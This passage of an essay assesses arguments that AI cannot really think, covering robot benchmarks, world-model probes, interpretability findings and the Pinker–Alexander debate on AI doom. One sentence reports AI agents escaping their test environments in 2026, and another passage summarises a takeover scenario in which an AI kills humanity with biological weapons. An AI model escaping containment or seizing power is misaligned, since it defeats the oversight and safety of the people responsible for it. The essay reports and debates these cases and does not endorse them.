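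Turing also discussed an objection close to Noë's fourth step, that no set of rules can cover everything people do, so people can't be machines. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replies that this confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. "Stop at red lights" is a rule of conduct, which a driver can question or ignore. The physical laws that govern the driver's nerves are laws of behaviour, which nobody can ignore. A language model calculates its probabilities by fixed arithmetic, but it can produce text that rejects a user's wording, suggests another, or breaks a rule of grammar on purpose. So Noë can't conclude that no rule-governed machine could resist its rules just because people resist theirs. He needs the claim that the machine's resistance would be empty because it doesn't care.

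Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This happened later than he predicted. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version with five-minute conversations, and judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Turing also expected that by 2000 people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted, but Noë still denies that machines think. Rapaport (2026), a computer scientist at Buffalo, accepts that language models may not be intelligent but argues that Turing was right because whether people take the models to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. Passing the test doesn't settle whether anyone should take the models' output at face value.

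The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a different lesson from Turing, which he called competence without comprehension. Noë explains the idea in a 2017 column for NHPR: Darwin showed that blind natural selection can produce the appearance of design, and Turing showed that a device without any insight can compute anything precise enough to be computed. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic solve a hard chemical problem without understanding the solution. Such examples put the burden of proof on those who say that competence without comprehension must have a limit, though they don't show that it has none. Dennett thought the real risk was that people would come to depend too much on machines, and Noë agreed. He imagined a failure of the electricity grid that sent people back to the nineteenth century without the skills their ancestors had.

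A system also doesn't need concerns to carry out a harmful plan. A heat-seeking missile changes course when its target does, though nothing matters to it. The smallpox virus can't feed itself or reproduce outside a host's cells, which makes it much less autonomous than Noë's amoeba, but smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century.

Noë's view would give us less reason to fear AI if he could show that only a creature with concerns keeps finding ways round unforeseen obstacles. It is natural for him to believe this, since he thinks irritation makes living things reorient themselves, and a tool without it might stall. But training can reward a program for getting past obstacles whether or not they bother it. The agents that got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 did not stall, and it is hard to say, as Noë's 2017 view would require, that their designers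 intended what they did.

### Robots

If Dreyfus was right about the body, language models should do badly at controlling one. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a direct test from November. The firm, which compares AI models, had each model control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

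The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at the abacus or at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with a single item of laundry in the washing machine. A ten-year-old can do these chores, but they involve cloth or awkward contact, and Dreyfus would have expected trouble with both.

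GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every attempt to play a melody on a toy piano. Noë would probably be unimpressed, because the test counted an attempt as a success if the last key presses matched the melody, and a player piano can also reproduce a melody.

Results on physical robots are lower but rising quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes tests by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent. The newer model tied knots in rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every program designed specifically to control robots, but finds that most tasks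 on real robots remain unsolved and that the robots are slow. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that language models mostly failed when controlling a robot's joints directly, but did much better when supervising an already trained controller.

The designer of one difficult set of robot tasks chose some, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, because he thought they needed a sense of force. Robots did them using only cameras, and he admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" what was possible. Predictions of failure based on what bodies seem to need have therefore held up poorly, although robots still struggle with laundry for now. Dreyfus could reply that engineers are taking his advice by giving the models bodies. But the robots are improving without the needs and the vulnerability to injury that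 he thought a humanlike learner would require.

### If mathematicians adopted a machine's notation

Suppose an AI system is working on a problem about knots, and its proofs run to hundreds of pages in the existing notation. The system introduces new symbols that shorten the proofs to ten pages. A few years later, mathematicians teach the notation to students who have never heard of the system. This case is plausible, since AI systems already produce proofs that mathematicians study.

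This would refute the claim that computers "invent no new language", if those words are taken in their ordinary sense. A notation is a small language, and a good one changes what people can do. Leibniz's symbols for calculus were easier to work with than Newton's, and British mathematicians who stuck with Newton's fell behind mathematicians elsewhere in Europe.

Noë could answer that the mathematicians invented the notation when they adopted the symbols, just as people, rather than clocks, keep time. But that answer would also take away much of Leibniz's credit. His symbols, too, became a notation only because other people adopted them, and Noë himself cites the philosopher R. G. Collingwood for the view that no painter or musician creates alone.

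A better answer is that the old notation never bothered the system. Long proofs may have lowered its score, but nothing irritated it, so the new notation didn't relieve any dissatisfaction with the old. This answer fits everything else Noë has written, but by giving it he would abandon the prediction and keep only the claim about what thinking is.

Noë might not mind. *AI as applied philosophy* (2011) quotes an early piece in which he asks whether an ant is smart or stupid, and denies that any experiment could settle the question, because intelligence is always partly a matter of interpretation. The position is respectable, but someone who holds it can't also use "computers cannot think" to predict what computers will be unable to do. The details of the case could still affect how he interprets it. If the system had proposed the notation unasked, defended it against referees and later dropped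 it for something better, its behaviour would look a lot like the struggle he describes. It would look much less like that if a mathematician had asked for shorter symbols.

### Consciousness

Noë treats thinking and consciousness as inseparable, since he holds that a creature with nothing to disturb it would have no language, no goals and no consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth separates them in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay published in Noema magazine in January 2026. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, so it is mainly about doing, while consciousness is mainly about being. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. People have both, and assume that the two always go together. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is rather similar inside to a language model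 but doesn't talk, and Seth points out that nobody seems to think it is conscious.

Seth doubts that ordinary computers could ever be conscious, for reasons similar to Noë's. Software can run on many kinds of hardware, but what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. An algorithm stays the same whether its steps take a microsecond or a million years, while a living thing has to keep resisting decay in real time. Seth also points out that everything most people agree is conscious is alive, and that simulating a brain may not produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet. He presents this as a minority view and admits that he might be wrong.

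But Seth allows an exception to the point that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Some processes are themselves computation, and simulating them can produce the real result, as when a simulated chess player delivers checkmate. He can therefore share much of Noë's picture of life and still write that AI systems "can certainly do things". His definition of intelligence, like Bostrom's of superintelligence, doesn't require conscious experience.

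In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) goes further than Seth and argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness either. He uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, and access consciousness, which only means that information is available to many parts of a system at once. Masley thinks current models can have as much access consciousness as thinking requires, but he doesn't claim that they feel anything.

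Seth worries about machines that seem conscious but aren't. He compares the impression to an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. People who can't stop feeling that a machine suffers may give it rights, and might then be unable to switch it off even when it acts against their interests.

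## The argument that learning from data cannot produce understanding

Noë's argument depends on what living creatures have at stake, so no change in training could answer it. Other critics leave open whether a machine could think, but argue that it could not come to think by learning from data, or at least not from the data and methods behind language models. Their arguments are more technical than Noë's, and some lead to predictions that researchers have tested.

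### The octopus and the parrots

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning connects form to something outside language, and they define it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate by using it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. For example, the i of "Open the window!" involves a real window and a wish to have it open. A model trained on text alone is given many e's but never an i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn how they are paired.

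Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, and small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words to real things. They gave the question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019,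 and its reply, "You're not going to get away with this!", didn't explain how to make a weapon.

Bender and Koller think more text wouldn't help, because the octopus can already listen for as long as it likes. Similarly, they see no reason to expect a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub to work out what a program will output if it never sees any of the code run. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner able to recognise such tests could learn some meaning from them, but they count this as partial access to the world outside the text. They make similar allowances for photos with captions and for sentences that people have labelled for meaning.

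These concessions matter in 2026 because developers now also train models on pictures, people's ratings and the results of running code. Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, since these chatbots learned from more than form, but we can no longer infer from their argument what the leading systems can't do.

Their case against pure text prediction also has a weak step. People keep forming new intentions, they say, so an octopus with no grasp of meaning would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But the octopus might instead find some compact structure that generates good replies, just as a child can learn to add without memorising every possible sum. Whether training on prediction produces such structure is a question for experiments.

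Bender's next paper on the subject, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), written with Timnit Gebru and two others, gave this view its slogan. It describes a language model as stitching together bits of language according to how often they go together, without reference to what they mean. Most of the paper concerns the energy that training uses, the prejudices in text from the internet, and readers who find meaning in fluent text that nobody meant, and these worries don't depend on whether the slogan is accurate. The slogan was still in use in 2026, when *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* treated the choice between stochastic parrots and "world models" as central to the field. A world model is an internal representation of whatever the data are about, which a system can use to work out what follows.

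One experiment comes close to giving the octopus a glimpse of the islands. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick described a small grid to GPT-3, which had trained only on text, and gave it a few examples of direction words such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could then use direction words that the examples had left out. It could still do this when they rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to attach the whole set to the grid. If a few examples can supply what text leaves out, the gap between form and meaning is much narrower than the octopus story suggests, even if, as Bender and Koller would say, relations between words only weakly reflect meaning.

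### A board inside the model

If a language model were only a parrot, its internal calculations should contain statistics about sequences but nothing resembling the things those sequences describe. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a player has to keep track of the board to know which moves are legal.

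Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game as a list of squares, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

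They then looked for the board inside the model:

1. They gave the model a list of moves and recorded its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to a prediction.
2. They trained a separate small network, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. In the best case the probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the squares. With an untrained model it was wrong about roughly 26 percent.
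3. They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe read it differently, for example as black instead of white.
4. They let the model finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

The last two steps matter most, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Judged against the altered board, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. It is hard to see how a model that only matched sequences could do this, since no sequence in its training data led to such a board.

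Later work strengthened the finding. The first probes had to be fairly complicated, which raised the suspicion that the probe was computing part of the result itself. Other researchers then found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of by color, and *From Tokens to States* (2026) puts its accuracy at more than 99 percent. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reached accuracies of up to 99 percent.

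Othello is an easy case in one respect, because the list of moves completely determines the board in a way that conversations don't determine what a coconut is. So the experiment refutes the general claim that prediction can't produce a model of what the data is about, but it doesn't show that text contains enough information to model everything people talk about.

### Texas, rabbits and sums

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for similar structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They approximated part of the network with 30 million "features", many of which are active when the text concerns something recognisable, such as Texas or rhymes with "it". They then traced which features influenced others and checked the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

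When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers found a path inside the model from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They also found a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, which the model might have learned because the two names often appear together. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

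More surprisingly, the model planned rhymes before writing the lines that ended with them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and they affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a poor description of how the model computes its output, even though it produces one token at a time.

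Skeptics can find support in the same study. To add 36 and 59, the model combines separate paths instead of using the method taught in schools. One path estimates that the answer is near 92, while another uses something like a memorised table to conclude that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as a person would. That explanation evidently came from human text, not from knowledge of its own workings. Yet the table is more useful than the word "memorised" suggests, because the entry for 6 and 9 was also active in very different contexts. These included astronomical measurements and a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

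Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned words in about half the poems. They offer their cases as proof that these mechanisms exist, but do not claim that the model always works this way.

### Good predictions from bad physics

The skeptics' best evidence comes from a model trained on planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also governs falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on orbits would make the same advance. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more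 than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A model that had found this law while learning to predict orbits should need few examples. This model predicted the forces badly. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The search found Newton's law every time for a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible.

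They found something similar with Othello. When they trained models to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The models had kept enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was all their training required. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found, because a representation can guide the task a model was trained on and still be a poor basis for a new one. The new task is the more informative test of how AI will behave in unfamiliar situations.

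In February 2026 Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had built their model. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated to it as two random words. It had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this imperfectly, so it couldn't calculate distances well. Liu and colleagues gave their own model ordinary continuous coordinates and also varied how many past positions it could see. They then measured how well simple probes could read off the force and the shape of the ellipse, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

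| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Better |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Worse |

The model fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, but it calculated the next position from the force, as Newton did, when the history was short. Two recent positions are enough for Newton's calculation but not enough to fit an ellipse easily.

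So learning from data does not in itself cause the failure that Vafa and colleagues found. But I hesitate to credit the model with Newton's discovery.

Liu and colleagues already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions, so they reduced the number of past positions the model could use. When the model could use more, it fitted ellipses instead, which gave better predictions. The researchers also had to know about force to look for it.

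Two other papers from 2026 disagree about whether language models can use a structure introduced in the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned random words to the squares of a grid. They did not show models the grid, only a long sequence of words produced by moving repeatedly from one square to a neighbouring one. The models' activations came to mirror the grid. The researchers then gave examples of a simple rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Even on a small grid, the freely downloadable models were right only about 40 percent of the time. Some of them passed 75 percent when the prompt listed the coordinates, so they could follow the rule but made little use of the grid represented in their activations. The leading companies' reasoning models, which write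 out intermediate steps, had limited success.

Seven months later, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, first gave models a few solved puzzles, each with the words arranged differently. The examples improved the results of nine models from seven families. The internal map was no more accurate, but erasing it now harmed the answers more, which indicates that the models had begun to rely on it. The models partly had the ability but needed examples to use it, whereas a person who had worked out the grid would probably not need to see other grids first.

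Models show the same unevenness in ordinary language. A model that learned in training who someone's mother is may be unable to name that woman's child. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that models reverse such facts easily when the facts are in the prompt, so the problem is how training stores them, not a failure to grasp the relation. The same review describes "Potemkin understanding", in which a model can, for example, explain a rhyme scheme correctly and then write a line that breaks it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics from linguistics, maintains that current models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics", although some earlier ones did. The evidence supports that modest claim. Models build representations of what their data describe, but these have gaps that nobody can yet predict.

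### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has another objection, to how language models produce text. A model bases each token on those before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later tokens. Suppose each step has an independent probability e of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the result. Then a chain of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.01, the chance of success is 37 percent at 100 steps and 0.004 percent at 1,000.

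The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are permanent. Suppose that the system catches and repairs 95 percent of them. Only 5 percent of the original errors remain, so the error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0005 per step:

| Steps | Success without repair | Success with 95 percent of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% |

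A system can take roughly 0.69/e steps before its chance of success drops to a half, where e is the chance of an uncorrected error at each step. That is 69 steps without repair and nearly 1,400 with it.

Liu and colleagues' experiment with planetary orbits shows how training can provide such repair. When their model learned only from exact positions, small errors in its predictions grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They then added random noise to the past positions during training, while still training the model to predict the correct next position. The model learned to correct for imperfect inputs, including its own earlier mistakes, and its predicted orbits became much more stable. Coding agents can do something similar by running their program, reading the error message and trying again.

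The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky. An average error rate of 1 percent could instead mean that one task in ten has an error rate of 10 percent per step and the other nine have no errors. In that case about 90 percent of 1,000-step tasks would succeed, compared with the 0.004 percent the formula predicts.

LeCun's argument still identifies a real difficulty. An error has to be noticed before it can be repaired, and errors are easier to notice in a program with tests than in a business plan whose results arrive in five years. A model that checks its own work may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. And the last row of the table shows that the odds eventually collapse even with good repair. But the same is true of people, who make mistakes in long calculations and still build bridges and write operating systems by checking as they go. A limit that applies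 to all step-by-step work can't show that machines will stay below people.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues more cautiously that ordinary language pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions over long interactions or after unfamiliar interventions. According to *The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026), LeCun argued in 2022 that scaling up language models could not by itself produce human-level intelligence. He still wants to build systems that learn from data, but of a different kind that would predict the consequences of actions, so his argument does little to reassure someone worried about AI in general.

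### A proof of impossibility

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer what they call a formal proof that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They don't share Searle's objection to computers, since they find it useful to think of human cognition as a form of computation, but they claim that finding the right computation is too hard.

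They imagine a learner that can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them. It must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to situations as a person might. The standard is very low. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those acceptable in situation s, then a program that picks at random succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The learner's program only has to beat this by a small margin, and the learner only has to find such a program some of the time. The theorem is that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. If the time doubles with each additional bit, for example, a problem of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

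The proof relies on the difficulty of another problem. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Complexity theorists have shown that telling these cases apart is intractable, given standard assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone with a machine for learning human behaviour could run it on the labelled strings and see whether the resulting program beat a coin toss. That would solve the hard problem quickly, so no such machine can exist.

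Guerzhoy found the gap in the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The hard problem allows the labels to follow any pattern, whereas human behaviour is structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs contain objects with edges and surfaces. A machine could learn what people do without being able to learn arbitrary strings. It wouldn't solve the hard problem, so the proof wouldn't rule it out. If the learner does have to cope with any pattern, the theorem shows only that some patterns can't be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

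Guerzhoy also points out that the mathematics of the proof would stay the same if one replaced "human-like AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that no machine could learn to do this in practice, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. The repaired proof would also have to account for the fact that every learning method finds some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images do well partly because their design suits the structure of images, and some design might suit human behaviour in the same way. Another possible repair is to find some part of human behaviour that no method can learn. Guerzhoy gives the example of a person encoding messages with a secret random key. No machine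 could learn to predict the coded messages without the key, but a machine could still be intelligent, since other people couldn't predict them either.

He argues only that this proof fails to rule out human-like AI, and doesn't claim to have shown that such AI is possible. Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that behave like people. Bostrom's superintelligence only has to outperform people. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became better at Go while predicting professionals' moves less well.

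### Complex systems and the best explanation

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith use the mathematics of complex systems to argue that machines will not achieve general intelligence or take over. They say that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that general intelligence would require a model of the human mind or something equally capable. But brains, like societies and languages, are complex systems. Their parts change and interact in new ways, and their behaviour depends on their whole history and surroundings, so no set of past data is a reliable sample of what they will do next. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody could write or train an adequate model of such a system.

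Landgrebe and Smith are right that exact prediction of such systems is out of reach, but useful behaviour often doesn't need it. Weather is a complex system, yet forecasts are good enough to plan a harvest, and engineers built aircraft without modelling a bird. Landgrebe and Smith also applied their argument to a testable case, predicting that machines would fail at open-ended human conversation. Their book came out a few months before ChatGPT, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* now takes it as obvious that people can have long, coherent conversations with the leading models. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that these conversations fall short of a person's in some ways, but that is a much weaker claim than impossibility and gives no reason why the shortfall should be permanent.

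The computer scientist Erik Larson makes a narrower argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction is working out what must follow from a rule, induction is generalising from many cases, and abduction is guessing the best explanation. A person who sees a wet street, for example, guesses that it has rained, unless the sky is clear and a nearby hydrant is broken. Older AI programs worked by deduction and machine learning works by induction, but Larson says that nobody has a theory of how to program abduction and that the other two can't be combined to produce it. Since people rely on abduction constantly, he sees no path from current methods to general intelligence.

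The missing theory is a less serious obstacle because people don't have to write the ability into the machine by hand. Training can produce abilities that designers couldn't have specified, and nobody programmed an Othello board into Othello-GPT. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom to ask about. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, became active although the prompt never mentioned it. These features led to the model's answer, a symptom that would help confirm the diagnosis. Inferring pre-eclampsia from the patient's symptoms is a guess at the best explanation, even if induction over medical text made it possible.

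It was also a textbook case, whose explanation doctors had written down many times. Larson's better example is the step from Kepler to Newton, where the explanation was a force that nobody had yet described. Vafa and colleagues' model didn't take that step, and Liu and colleagues' model took it only after people had restricted it to the past two positions. Larson's argument is therefore strongest for explanations that are new to everyone, and the new results in mathematics and science test it better than textbook diagnoses do.

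## Skeptics who accept that AI is powerful but doubt that it will take over

Larson expects machines to fall short of people in at least one important respect. Steven Pinker's case against AI doom would mostly hold even if Larson is wrong. In autumn 2026 Pinker defended it in a long written argument with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and covers the plains with factories. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way and kills them with biological weapons.

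On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined, saying that such debates reward zingers and dominance, and set out his arguments in writing instead. He apologised for any offence but still called most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), in which he quoted and answered Pinker's arguments and expressed considerable anger about his public writing on the subject. On 23 November Pinker followed with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay that takes more than fifty minutes to read.

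Pinker and Alexander are closer than their tone suggests. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, points out that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Pinker lists safeguards such as legal liability for harm. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and thinks humanity will need a permanent ban on smarter-than-human minds if alignment research fails. He has put the chance that AI wipes people out at between one in five and one in three.

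### Is intelligence one thing?

Pinker begins his letter by arguing that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power, with animals at the bottom, then dull people, clever people and AI, and an all-knowing superintelligence at the top. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

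Alexander replies that his case doesn't depend on anything so philosophical. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass people. In 2022, GPT-3 couldn't reliably work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, while Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 solved the problem easily. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good argument that it will do so at or just below human ability.

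He is right about that, but a series can keep rising without passing every mark. The series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reaches 1. Alexander needs some reason to think the limit is above human level. Some decent reasons are that human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and that programs have already passed people in chess, Go and some of mathematics. But these reasons apply to abilities one at a time, and Pinker objects to adding the abilities up.

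Pinker had made the complaint before, in an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in June 2022 about whether ever larger models would end up doing all human intellectual work. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls that GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker more than its abilities did, while he and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities. In Pinker's contribution, *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples…*, he called "general intelligence" meaningless as a goal for engineers. He proposed defining intelligence as the use of information to reach a goal in some environment, so that a move can be clever under one set of rules and stupid under another. A month later he and Aaronson were arguing over whether "superintelligence" is a coherent concept. Aaronson gave a qualified yes, because he couldn't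 supply necessary and sufficient conditions for it but could imagine things an AI might do that would convince him.

We can compare the capabilities of some systems without measuring how far apart they are. If one system does everything another does at least as well, and some things better, it is more capable. This is roughly true of GPT-6 compared with GPT-3. It is not true of GPT-6 and a person, since each does things the other can't, and asking which is more intelligent overall may have no answer. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, better than the best people in practically every field, is a comparison of this kind. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 admission that intelligence is "what the tests test". Even if Brock is right,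 the concept of superintelligence still makes sense, though his argument counts against talk of a mind a thousand times as intelligent as Einstein's.

### What test scores show

Alexander also makes the more ambitious reply that intelligence may be something like a single thing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, for general factor. Pinker himself has defended *g*. Alexander adds that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, across primate species and, more loosely, in birds, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

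Suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one test will, on average, score one standard deviation above average on another. A single factor can account for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 percent, of the variation in the scores. Such correlations are useful for prediction, and they refute the claim that being good with words is unrelated to being good with numbers.

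The general factor doesn't show that there is one underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson explained why in 1916. Imagine that a mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities, and that each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250, so their scores will correlate at 250/500, which is again 0.5. A statistician who analyses the ten tests will find the same general factor, with the same 55 percent of the variance, even though these minds have no general ability. Shalizi, the statistician who compared language models to library catalogues, has used simulations like this to argue that *g* is a statistical myth. That may be too strong, since Thomson's example shows only that the correlations are consistent with either one general ability or many small ones.

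Pinker's position in 2022 already allowed for this. He said he was not talking about *g*, which he compared to horsepower, a meaningful measurement of a car that doesn't explain what makes the car move. So Alexander's objection, which cites Pinker's own writing on *g* against him, is weaker than it seems. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania suggests that people may confuse *g* with a single scale of intelligence that runs across species and on to machines because they have spent years defending *g* against bad objections.

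The animal studies are interesting but provide only weak evidence here. Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour, including tool use and deception, in 62 primate species, and found that species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others. Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 36 species, from elephants to sparrows, only two tests of self-control. These results support the common-sense view that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice, but they don't rule out highly specialized abilities. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the American West, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds a large share of them months later, which no chimpanzee or human could do.

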